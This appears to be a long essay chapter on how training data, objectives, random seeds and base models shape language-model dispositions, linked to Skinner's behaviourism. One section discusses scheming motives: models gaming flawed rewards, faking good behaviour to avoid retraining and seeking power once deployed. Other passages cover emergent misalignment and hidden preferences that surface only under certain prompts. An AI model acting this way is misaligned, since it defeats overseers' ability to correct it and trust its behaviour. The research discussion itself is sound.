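The first and third rows used the same text, yet the results differ by a factor of four, which no one could have predicted from the text alone. The choice of text did affect how much misalignment students acquired. Other students gave misaligned answers 71.5% of the time after learning from their teachers on a broad set of everyday prompts, and 31.8% of the time after learning on mathematics problems. In the notation $M = F(D, O;\ A, w_0, U, s)$, the teacher's probabilities belong to the objective $O$, so a training-data explanation that mentions only $D$ leaves them out.

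### Pretraining on documents about AI

If the Assistant draws on characters in the training text, adding better AI characters to that text should improve the Assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens each. One learned from ordinary text, and another from text filtered to remove most discussions of AI. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles and science fiction, that showed AI systems in difficult situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

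The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the model's own. The researchers had generated the artificial documents from 2,671 of the questions and held back the other 1,503, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

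| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last row is the best evidence that text about characters shapes dispositions, because the experimenters chose the text in advance and the effect carried over to questions the text didn't cover. The effect also survived post-training. When both models were then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on the good documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

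Other results fit the persona rule less well. After post-training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI did better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior makes it easier for later training to remove, which may be right but was proposed after the fact. Documents about well-behaved AI also failed to protect a model from emergent misalignment. An account that treats training text as an unordered collection can't explain the large effect of timing either. Adding a tenth as many documents in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding them throughout (15.2% bad choices after post-training, against 13.2%).

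The experiment is limited because the researchers had the resources for only one run of each model, and because choosing between two written options is very different from acting. Other studies disagree about how the effect develops. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) found almost no effect at the end of pretraining. Its model scored 52.1% on a test of the desired character and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a gap that chance could easily produce. The benefit appeared only after post-training had tied the character to the model's own answers.

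Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a finished 8-billion-weight model on 3,000 documents linking AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on their test of compassionate reasoning, against 40% for a model they had trained on example conversations, but the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the conversations. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The effect in Tice's models lasted through more than two million training conversations, but those models had been trained on roughly a thousand times as much text about good AI. The amount of text may explain the difference, though nobody has varied it systematically.

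Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their model may leave something out, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is like an actor whose own aims are unknown, which people in the field picture as a tentacled monster, the "shoggoth", behind a friendly mask. In between, the network might contain a simple mechanism that switches between characters, for instance to keep users engaged, even if no character cares about engagement.

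One of their experiments suggests that post-training changes more than what the model writes as the Assistant. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a *user*, who was flipping a coin to decide whether to give the model a probability puzzle or ask it to help poison a city's water. The model predicted the outcome that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the outcome that led to the poisoning request 1% of the time. Its pretrained version gave the two outcomes about even odds across many variations of the test.

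They also admit that their account relies on an inductive bias that is not in the text. They expect training to reuse the characters a network already has, as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. The essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* is more doubtful and calls persona theory an incomplete model of current and future AI behavior, mainly because post-training uses more and more reinforcement learning. Networks have learned superhuman chess and Go from random starting weights with no human examples, so whatever they pursue can't come from characters in a text. A language model that learns enough from rewards might likewise acquire dispositions that no character in its training text had.

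### Motives that fit the reward

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, ask which dispositions rewards would produce. Their answer resembles Skinner's selection by consequences, except that the consequences select computations inside the network, which they call cognitive patterns. When a model's action earns a high reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that led to it, so by the end of training the most influential patterns should be those whose actions tended to earn rewards. They define a motivation as a pattern that favors actions predicted to bring about some result. They use the word to predict behavior, without claiming that the network contains anything like a human motive.

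To find out whether training would favor a given motivation, they draw a diagram of causes. It runs from the model's actions to the reward, and from the reward to the pattern's influence once the model is in use. One then asks whether pursuing the result in question would also raise the reward. Consider a coding model whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a second model that rates the answer. A model that simply tries to write correct code will do well but not best, because some tests contain mistakes and the rating model has tastes that can be exploited. **If the reward is flawed, training favors something other than what the developers intended.**

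Several motivations would earn the maximum, and Mallen and Shlegeris sort them into three groups. They behave alike in training and differ elsewhere.

| What drives the model | Why it earns the full reward | When developers offer a reward for doing harm | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, or something very close to it | it pursues the reward directly | takes the reward | probably keeps doing what training would reward |
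| A long-term goal, such as making paperclips | it has to do well in training to gain influence later | is likely to refuse, so that developers don't retrain it | tries to gain power |
| A patchwork of narrow habits | each habit suits some of the training tasks | depends on the habits | depends on the habits, and may resemble training |

This is the same problem as in the lamp example, with motives in place of rules. Every motive in the table fits the complete record of rewards, so the record can't determine which one the model will follow. Mallen and Shlegeris attribute the choice to what they call implicit priors, meaning everything that matters besides selection. Habits from pretraining are one example. Many current models, they write, probably finish training without ever having tried some forms of cheating that would have earned more reward, so they stay closer to the pretrained model.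 Other priors favor different motives. Simple, general motives may be easier for a network to represent than a patchwork of specific ones. There are far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which makes a long-term goal more likely. But a model with a long-term goal has to work out each time why it should behave well for now, and a network might favor quicker computations.

The post gives no weights for these considerations, so it can't rank the three rows. As Mallen and Shlegeris point out, their definition of motivation is broad enough to describe any behavior, because one can always posit a motive to do exactly what the model did. Someone who named the motive only after seeing the behavior would be making Skinner's mistake with the painting. The third column of the table avoids this mistake, because developers can make the offer before they know which kind of model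 they have, so the post does more than relabel what models do. The test separates a model that wants reward from one with a long-term goal, but it can't reliably distinguish a model with a long-term goal from one that behaves well for its own sake, since both would refuse.

Readers challenged the post's treatment of priors. One fairly objected that counting possible goals proves nothing unless one knows which of them a neural network is inclined to learn. Another asked why speed should count as a prior, since slowness could hurt a pattern only by lowering its reward. The reply was that some limits have nothing to do with reward. For example, a Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only so many steps in sequence before it produces a token. A third reader thought that the first dangerous models would be far from maximizing their reward, so the priors deserved most of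 the attention. That reader added that companies now shape their models largely with written descriptions of good character, a method that fits the post's account awkwardly. Mallen answered that training on such text is also a form of selection.

Oliver Habryka, another commenter, thought the biggest omission was reflection. He expected capable models to think about their own aims and revise them, and he expected this to be among the main influences on what they want. In a May 2026 clarification, Mallen agreed that reflection might even be the dominant cause and wished the original post had made this clearer. Mallen still thinks the post's model is useful, especially in the short to medium term, but compares AI systems with people. Our ancestors' survival explains why we care about status and children but leaves out much of what culture has since added, and Mallen expects something similar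 once AI systems can remember, communicate with one another and keep learning while in use. Even a complete record of the training text and rewards would then omit part of the history that shaped the model.

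## 2025–2026: The same training data given to different networks

Researchers can test whether data determine a model's dispositions by training several networks on the same data and comparing the results. In the formula $M = F(D, O;\ A, w_0, U, s)$, they hold the data $D$ and the objective $O$ fixed and change something else, such as the starting weights or the order of the text. If James Betker was right that only the dataset matters, the networks should all turn out alike.

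McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies learned from the same examples and differed only in random seed. On the standard test they all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The copies had learned rules that gave the same answers on ordinary examples but different answers on others. McCoy and colleagues attributed this to BERT's weak inductive bias, meaning that little in the network favors one such rule over another, so which one it learns depends on chance.

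### Recognizing a model by its writing

Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, looked for differences between models in ordinary text. They gave each model the first 50 characters of a million web pages and had it continue each one. They then trained a classifier to identify which model had written each text. With three models, random guessing would be right a third of the time.

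Three of the models had a billion weights each, had learned from the same 100 billion tokens, and differed only in random seed. They scored similarly on common-sense tests (71.6%, 70.8% and 71.0% on one test), but the classifier still identified the right model for 46.1% of the texts.

The table compares this with other differences between models. Because the chance level varies, the last column rescales accuracy as $(a - c)/(1 - c)$, where $a$ is the accuracy and $c$ is the chance level, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1.

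| What differed | Chance | Accuracy | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, training text and much else | 16.7% | 85.0% | 82% |
| Number of weights (0.5, 1 or 3 billion) | 33.3% | 55.6% | 33% |
| Learning rate, which sets the size of each training step | 33.3% | 49.4% | 24% |
| Random seed | 33.3% | 46.1% | 19% |
| Starting weights only | 33.3% | 39.9% | 10% |

The comparison is rough, since telling six models apart is a different task from telling three apart. But the training text probably accounts for much of the result in the first row, because many of the features that distinguished the models were traces of how developers had prepared their text, such as leftover web-page tags.

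Models trained with different seeds differed mostly in how often they used particular words. A classifier that only counted words did nearly as well as the full one (44.5%). Suzuki and colleagues think such differences are unlikely to cause practical problems. They also found that the differences fade during training. When they trained models on a trillion tokens, the classifier did worse at later stages than at early ones, whether the models differed in the order of the text or in their starting weights.

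Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models with different seeds quickly become similar during training, then diverge sharply, and then slowly converge again. Larger models converged again faster, and the smallest never did. Models converged more reliably on common words and function words such as "the" than on rare words. The convergence of larger models fits Izzo's finding that copies of the larger Pythia models resembled each other more than they resembled the frequencies in their training text.

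Networks of different design also behave alike on average. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared more than 1,400 training snapshots of models with three designs, two collections of text, and between 14 million and 12 billion weights. Three quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words: how common the word is, how often it follows the words before it, and how close its meaning is to the context. Grammar is also fairly stable across seeds. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds in 3,264 combinations of grammatical feature and training setup. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the best and the worst seed had a median of 0.020 and a mean of 0.061.

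Findings on benchmark scores are less consistent. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of models with 1.3 billion weights varied greatly across eight seeds, even when only the starting weights differed. Suzuki's models were about the same size and trained on the same number of tokens, but they scored close to one another. Suzuki compared only three seeds, however, and eight are more likely to include an unusually good or bad run.

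### A lottery in pretraining

Chance in pretraining can also affect the results of later fine-tuning. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 copies of a small Transformer on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements never gave a city's coordinates, so the network had to infer the map from them. The copies differed only in their starting weights and the order of the statements, and their final prediction errors were all within 5% of one another.

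Yang and Park then fine-tuned every copy on a new task, which was to give the angle between the line joining two cities and the line joining two others. In the training examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test mixed the two groups. The median accuracy on new examples of the same kind as the training examples was 89%, but accuracy on mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 of the 278 copies scored 30% or more.

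Pretraining error was little help in finding these 15. Only two of them were among the 27 copies with the lowest error, about as many as a random choice would have produced. Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven copies fourteen times each, with the examples in a different order each time. For clearly good and clearly bad copies, this made much less difference than the pretraining seed. Only the copies in between varied much from one run to the next. When the researchers combined the starting weights of some copies with the text order of others, neither the weights nor the order alone predicted success.

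The cause was the network's internal map of the cities. When Yang and Park supplied each city's true coordinates throughout training, accuracy on mixed examples rose from 17% to 90%, but when they supplied shuffled coordinates it stayed at 17%. Training two poor copies to match a good copy's internal activity raised their accuracy to 28% and 27%, while training them to match its predictions left their accuracy at 7%.

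This is awkward for Skinner's argument that explanations can leave out inner states. One of the poor copies had the same history as the good one except for chance, and it already made the same top prediction as the good one 81% of the time. An observer who studied only the two networks' behavior would have had little reason to expect them to learn so differently. Examining the copies' internal activity helped somewhat. The 10% of copies whose internal activity looked best included 7 of the 15 good ones.

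The networks were tiny and their world was artificial. The spread was narrower in Pythia models, which learned from real text. Ten copies of the 410-million-weight version learned invented facts about which city a person lives in and which country that city is in. When asked which country the person lives in, the copies were right between 30% and 54% of the time.

### Separating chance from bias

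A network can favor some tokens over others before it has learned anything. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random strings of tokens to untrained Transformers. The networks predicted a few tokens far more often than the rest of the vocabulary of about 50,000, and the top one appeared 58.5 times as often as random picking would produce. Li and colleagues traced this to the networks' design. The usual activation functions are asymmetric, so they push the network's internal activity in the same direction whatever the input, and attention strengthens the effect.

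A network's design systematically makes it favor one token, and its random starting weights determine which one. A network with 1.2 billion weights favored one token with one random seed and a different token with another, whatever the length of the input. The strength of the preference depends heavily on the design. The favorite made up less than 0.1% of the predictions in a network built like Meta's LLaMA-2, against as much as 10.2% in the large network.

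Li and colleagues found that these early preferences leave a trace that lasts through training, and their method, SeedPrint, uses this trace to distinguish models that differ only in their starting weights. This is compatible with the fading that Suzuki and colleagues saw, because a trace can remain in a network without showing much in ordinary text.

One can separate the two kinds of variation by training several copies of each kind of learner. Let $y_{b,s}$ be the score on some disposition of a learner of kind $b$ with seed $s$. Then

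$$y_{b,s} = \mu + \beta_b + \varepsilon_{b,s}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\beta_b$ is the systematic bias of that kind of learner, and $\varepsilon_{b,s}$ is chance. Averaging over $n$ seeds divides the typical size of the chance part by $\sqrt{n}$ and leaves $\beta_b$ alone. With three seeds, which is all that most of these experiments can afford, the chance part is still 58% as large as in a single run.

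Biderman and colleagues point out that averaging over seeds is a decision to treat the details of each run as noise. This makes sense for someone studying Transformers in general. It makes less sense for a company that trains one large model and gives it to millions of people, because those people also get the details of that run, $\varepsilon_{b,s}$.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Most developers start from an existing pretrained model, so choosing a learner mainly means choosing a base model. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) compared the influence of the base model with that of the fine-tuning data. They measured 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgment that psychologists first described in people. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. To test for it, they asked a model what share of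 something it would allocate, then asked again after mentioning 74%. If the answer moved toward that number, the model got a positive score on a scale from −1 to 1.

They chose two bases, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose fine-tuned versions had opposite biases on some tests. On one test of whether beliefs distort logical judgment, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. They then fine-tuned each base on its own data and on the other's, with three seeds for every combination.

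Each model's 32 scores can be treated as a point in space, which gives a distance between any two models. Models with different bases were on average 12% farther apart than models with the same base (1.327 against 1.183). Models with different fine-tuning data were only 4% farther apart than models that shared it (1.282 against 1.235). A standard measure of how cleanly groups separate, where 1 is perfect separation, was 0.104 for grouping by base, 0.028 for grouping by fine-tuning data and 0.014 for random groups.

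The base model mattered more than the fine-tuning data, but a separation of 0.104 is weak, and two models with the same base still differed a good deal. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from pretraining, which is fair as a comparison of the two factors but overstates how much pretraining explains overall. They used light fine-tuning, which may have made the base model matter more, but the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fully fine-tuned.

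The experiment can't show why the base model matters, because OLMo and T5 differ in design, size and pretraining text. If pretraining text counts as part of a model's history, the base model's influence is partly the influence of data.

### Love and freedom

The base model also affects reward models, which score answers. Developers use these scores in post-training to teach an assistant what people prefer. They make a reward model by training an existing language model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other.

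*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases From Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) had reward models score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to forms of "Freedom".

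The pattern held across ten leading reward models. The top ten answers of the models built on Gemma included, on average, five words about relationships and none about individual achievement. For the models built on Llama, the averages were 3.67 and 2.33. The choice of base model accounted for just over a quarter of the variation in how differently the reward models ranked tokens.

Christian and colleagues found the same leaning in the probabilities that the models gave to words before any post-training. They also compared every Llama 3 model from 1 to 70 billion weights with every Gemma 2 model. In all 21 pairs, Llama leaned more toward "Freedom" than Gemma did, which is hard to attribute to chance differences between random seeds.

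They then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma with identical settings and the same 77,000 preference pairs. The gap between the two narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. With another dataset, it took about 100,000 pairs to reduce the gap between Llama and Gemma, and a reward model built on the Chinese model Qwen still differed from both after that many pairs. Each run used a fixed seed, so it is unknown how much results vary between runs, and the agreement across 21 pairs is better evidence of a systematic bias.

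A biased reward model can add to a bias in the assistant itself. In theory, training on rewards turns a base model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ into

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to question $x$ and $\beta$ sets how much rewards count. Suppose a base gives "Freedom" twice the probability of "Love", and a reward model built on the same base gives "Freedom" a score high enough to multiply its odds by 1.5. The assistant then prefers "Freedom" by 3 to 1, though nobody has collected any data that favor it.

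### Numbers that carry a preference

Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is a striking example of how a network affects what it learns from its data. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a student, another copy of the same model without the instruction, on the rest. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it often answers "cat", although its fine-tuning data never mentions cats.

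Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, kept the numbers and changed how the student learns from them. LoRA, a common and cheap method of fine-tuning, leaves each of the model's weight matrices $W_0$ as it is and trains a small addition:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ determines how many numbers $B$ and $A$ contain, and so how complicated a change training can make. Before fine-tuning, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After fine-tuning on numbers generated by a teacher model that strongly favored wolves, it mentioned them in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32, 22.0% at rank 256 and 10.3% at rank 512. With full fine-tuning, which can change every weight freely, the effect disappeared. The effect was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and no rank produced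 it for dolphins.

The effect also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of each conversation. Qwen's system prompt tells the model that it is Qwen. The table shows how often the student mentioned wolves, at rank 8, when the researchers trained and tested it with different system prompts.

| System prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
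|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen..." | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| "You are ChatGPT..." | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

The student with the strongest preference for wolves almost never mentioned them when the prompt identified it as Qwen. A tester who used only that prompt would have missed the preference. Similarly, the standard test did not detect the hostile behavior that returned when a prompt resembled the training data.

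The effect doesn't require LoRA, although Nief and colleagues called it an artifact of LoRA. Tang, Anand and Paulo later produced it with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model, using the simplest standard optimizer at a much higher learning rate than usual (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026). The update method still strongly affects how much of a preference is transferred.

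Researchers also disagree about whether the teacher and student must start from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must, because the numbers resemble noise that carries meaning only for a network with the same internal structure. Tang and colleagues tested this with Pythia models that shared some properties but not others. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

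| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not text order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Text order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect therefore doesn't require the student and teacher to share starting weights, though sharing them made it much stronger in Pythia. In the OLMo family it made little difference. The median rise there was 2.5 points for students that shared neither starting weights nor pretraining text with their teacher, and 2.1 for those that shared only the starting weights.

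The preference seems to pass from teacher to student in a fairly simple form. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces it to a single direction in the teacher's internal activity. When the researchers removed this direction while the teacher wrote its numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. When they added the direction to a model with no instruction about animals, that model's students acquired the preference. Tang and colleagues found that part of the signal is how often each number occurs. Replacing the teacher's numbers with random draws at the same frequencies kept between 40% and 92% of the effect in Pythia and between 5% and 36% in OLMo.

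The numbers do contain information about the preference, which a patient analyst might find, but its effect depends on the student. Tang and colleagues gave each snapshot of one model a score for how well it passes on a preference and another for how well it picks one up. The product of the two scores, corrected for how close together the snapshots were in training, explained 90% to 97% of the variation between snapshots in held-out cases. Such a product could not describe Garcia's rats, because their learning depended on the particular combination of cue and outcome.

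### Forecasts from inside the network

If the result of fine-tuning depends so much on the network, examining the network beforehand should help predict it. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (*Predicting Alignment Generalization With Value Representations*, 2026) tested this idea with 66 values from the document Anthropic uses to describe how its Claude models should behave. They fine-tuned four base models on one value at a time and measured how this changed each model's adherence to the other values, using more than 11,000 situations in which two values conflict.

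They scored the spread from one value to another as a share of the possible change. If a model acted on the second value with frequency $a$ before training and $a'$ afterward, the spread was

$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \geq a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

A rise from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5, because it closes half of the remaining gap.

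Liu and colleagues then tried to forecast $G$ from the base model. For each value, they subtracted the network's average internal activity on answers that oppose the value from its average activity on answers that support it. This difference gave each value a direction, and they predicted that the effects of training on one value would spread most to values with similar directions. The predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with the measured spread, which corresponds to about 20% of the variation in rank. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave a correlation of only 0.05. The highest possible correlation for this kind of forecast was 0.89, because it predicts the same spread from honesty to kindness as from kindness to honesty, and the real effects aren't symmetrical.

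The forecast is modest, but it is made before fine-tuning, whereas Zhang and colleagues' method needed some results from afterward. The forecast also relies on the kind of evidence Skinner thought an analyst didn't need. It requires a finished pretrained model, so a developer can't use it to predict the effects of text that no network has been trained on.

The base models agreed closely about which values are similar, with an average correlation of 0.84 across models and training methods. This is compatible with the finding about love and freedom, because two models can both place love close to friendship and far from ambition and still rank these values differently.

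### How large a share each factor has

The shares measured in these experiments don't hold in general, because they depend on how much each factor varied. Similarly, genes explain more of the variation in height in a country where everyone eats well than in one where some children go hungry. Itzhak and colleagues compared two very different base models and two sets of ordinary instructions, so the base model was bound to look important. If one of the sets had been the insecure code that turns chatbots hostile, the fine-tuning data would surely have explained a larger share.

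With that caution, the random seed has a small effect on the ordinary writing of large models, and the effect shrinks with more training. The seed can have a large effect on what a model learns later and on how it handles cases unlike its training examples. These differences are due to chance, and nobody can predict which run will turn out best. The base model has a systematic effect. Llama and Gemma differed in the same direction at every size, and in the one direct comparison the base model mattered more than ordinary fine-tuning data. The method of updating can determine whether a model acquires a strong preference for an animal or none, but its effects vary so much between animals that they are hard to call a bias toward anything.

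Once the kind of network is fixed, then, the training data nearly determine a large model's dispositions for common words, but they do not determine many of the dispositions that people care about. It is still unclear how much of the base model's influence comes from its pretraining text and how much from its design. To find out, researchers would have to pretrain the same network on different text, and different networks on the same text, before swapping the fine-tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining models from scratch but decided it would cost too much.

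## 2023–2026: Whether language models vindicate Skinner

In the data-swapping experiments, much of a model's behavior depended on the text it learned from, and several writers have concluded that Skinner was right, or at least half right. *Do Large Language Models Vindicate Skinner's Approach to Language?* argues that chatbots undermine Chomsky's framework by showing that a learner can get language from experience and that reinforcement is crucial to the process. Wang and Ma want linguists to move from Chomsky's rationalism back toward approaches like Skinner's, which treat language as a skill shaped by a speaker's surroundings. ABAI (2025), the behavior analysts' association, pointed its blog readers to an article arguing that only behaviorism can help people understand autonomous AI.

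The psychologist Howard Gardner cheered Chomsky's 1971 attack on Skinner. Skinner, by then elderly and a neighbor, used to tease him, "One day, you will see through all this cognitive baloney." In *Could B.F. Skinner—the archetypical behaviorist psychologist—have been right* (2026), Gardner partly concedes. He argues that AI needs only a great many examples, without preparation by evolution or special mental faculties, and that it usually reaches the same conclusions as well-educated people. Critics object that children need far fewer examples. Gardner replies that children learn more from each one because adults simplify their speech and provide helpful settings.

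Steven Pinker's reply, printed below the essay, separates three things that people mean by "Skinner": a theory of learning by association, a refusal to explain behavior by mental states, and a program of applications such as teaching machines. Pinker grants that language models lend the learning theory some support, but he thinks they count against the refusal of mental states. He also thinks today's AI tutors impress people because they understand the pupil, which Skinner's machines made no attempt to do. The evidence does differ considerably between the learning theory and the refusal of mental states.

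### Prediction and reward

Skinner's theory of learning was mainly about consequences, and a language model does most of its learning without any. In pretraining, the network reads a context $c$ and the token $t$ that actually came next. The optimizer then changes the weights $w$ to make $t$ more probable:

$$\Delta w = \eta\, \nabla_w \log p_w(t \mid c)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and $\nabla_w$ gives the direction in which changing the weights raises the next quantity fastest. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answer $y$ to a question $x$, gets a reward $r$, and changes by

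$$\Delta w = \eta\, r\, \nabla_w \log p_w(y \mid x)$$

The formulas differ in where the word comes from: $t$ comes from the text, whereas $y$ has to come from the model. They are otherwise similar enough that one could call pretraining reinforcement with $r$ always equal to 1. Herbert Roitblat, a critic of the models, does use "reinforcement" this way in *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding* (2024), for any change of weights that makes a word more probable in its context. But suppose an untrained network spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens and gets a reward of 1 for continuing "to be or not to" with "be" and 0 for anything else. It would learn nothing until it produced "be", which would take 50,000 attempts on average. In pretraining, it learns from the first reading. A rat also has to press the bar before a pellet can reinforce pressing, so only the second formula resembles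 learning in Skinner's box.

Pretraining resembles Skinner's explanation of why "red, white" prompts "blue". Language models show that a learner can get much further from exposure alone than Skinner's critics expected, but he wanted a theory of reinforcement.

Whether reinforcement is crucial depends on what it is crucial for. GPT-2 and the small networks in the grammar benchmark learned whatever grammar they have without rewards. Rewards are used only in part of post-training, the shorter stage of training. The comparison with Skinner fits that part well. He defined verbal behavior as behavior reinforced through the mediation of other persons, and a company that trains a model on people's choices between two answers reinforces the model's behavior in almost exactly that way. Children, however, don't get exposure to language first and reinforcement later, because listeners respond to them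 from their first words.

### Rewarding the steps of an argument

Behavior analysts have paid particular attention to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Hank Schlinger, who once argued Skinner's side in a debate with Gardner, discusses an example with two coauthors in *Reasoning Machines and Mediational Theory*. A juggler has 16 balls, half of them are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. A person or a model that works step by step finds first that 8 are golf balls and then that 4 of those are blue. In their account, each step is a verbal response that reinforces the step before it and sets the occasion for the next.

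Schlinger and colleagues describe two ways of training a language model. A terminal reward depends only on the final answer and strengthens every step that led there. If the correct answer is 4, a model that subtracts 12 from 16 for no reason still gets the reward, which strengthens the bad step along with the answer. A process reward scores each step, like an algebra teacher who wants to see the work. They think the process reward works best for both people and computers, but they give no data.

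The match with Skinner's theory is looser than they suggest. Under a terminal reward, the steps do not reinforce one another, because a single score at the end strengthens them all. Under a process reward, a grader scores each step, whereas the light in a pigeon's box becomes a reinforcer by regularly coming before food. They also write that AI developers arrived at these methods "entirely without reference to behavioral theory", in which case the resemblance would independently confirm Skinner's theory. But Harvard's *Pivotal role of reinforcement learning in modern large language models* treats operant conditioning as the prehistory of reinforcement learning. If the engineers' method descends from Skinner's, that descent could explain the resemblance.

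### A rule that stopped being true

Behavior analysts have repeatedly found that people who have been told a rule are slow to change their behavior when the rule stops working. Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026), in *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, tested language models for the same effect. A model played 80 rounds of rock-paper-scissors and chose before each round whether to face Sam or Alex. For the first 40 rounds one opponent, say Sam, was the better choice, and the model would win 70% of rounds against Sam, tie 15% and lose 15%. For the last 40 rounds the odds were reversed, so Alex was the better choice.

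In some runs the prompt included a rule such as "Sam is not very good at this game", which was useful at first but misleading after the odds changed. The experimenters tested four models that were current in January 2026, with extended reasoning on and off. All four stuck to the rule to some extent after the change. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast hardly adjusted, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 were more flexible. Extended reasoning made a limited difference that varied by model.

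This looks like a very human mistake, and one that pigeons could not make because they cannot be told that Sam plays badly. Its connection to reinforcement is less clear. A chatbot's weights do not normally change while someone is using it, so a win against Alex added text to the conversation but did not alter the model. The experiment measured how much a trained model relies on a user's statement when the results contradict it. Post-training rewards models for doing what users ask, which may be why they followed the rule for so long. That explanation comes after the fact, but experimenters could test it by giving copies of one model different amounts of this training before the game.

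Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt conclude that this insensitivity is "not uniquely human", which is true in the sense that the models are not human. But the models learned from human writing and might have acquired the insensitivity from it, so they are poor evidence for a general law that covers learners of every kind.

### Whether the inside of a network matters

Pinker says that language models are "certainly not stimulus-response machines" and thinks they work because they depart from behaviorism. He describes as cognitive their hidden layers, their embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words inside the network) and their attention heads, which determine how much each earlier word counts. In *Language Models are not Intelligence Models*, Roitblat argues that they are stimulus-response machines, with the context as the stimulus, the next token as the response, and statistical summaries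 in the layers between. He thinks they fall short of intelligence because they repeat behaviorism.

Roitblat is right in a narrow sense, because a network with fixed weights turns each context into a set of probabilities, much as a calculator turns keystrokes into a display. The important question is whether the states in between help explain anything. Skinner's critics could observe an animal's behavior but did not know the mechanism behind it, so they had to show that mental processes were *necessary* to explain the behavior. Roitblat argues that the reverse holds for a language model. We know its mechanism, so anyone who credits it with understanding has to justify doing so.

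To say what would justify it, Roitblat borrows a distinction that Kenneth MacCorquodale, who later defended Skinner against Chomsky, drew with Paul Meehl in 1948. Electrical resistance only summarizes a relation between voltage and current, so it cannot explain that relation. Electrons are supposed to exist whether or not anyone is measuring a voltage, and they can explain the relation. If "reasoning" just means a high score on a reasoning test, it can't explain the score. Skinner had made the same point about using musical ability to explain piano playing.

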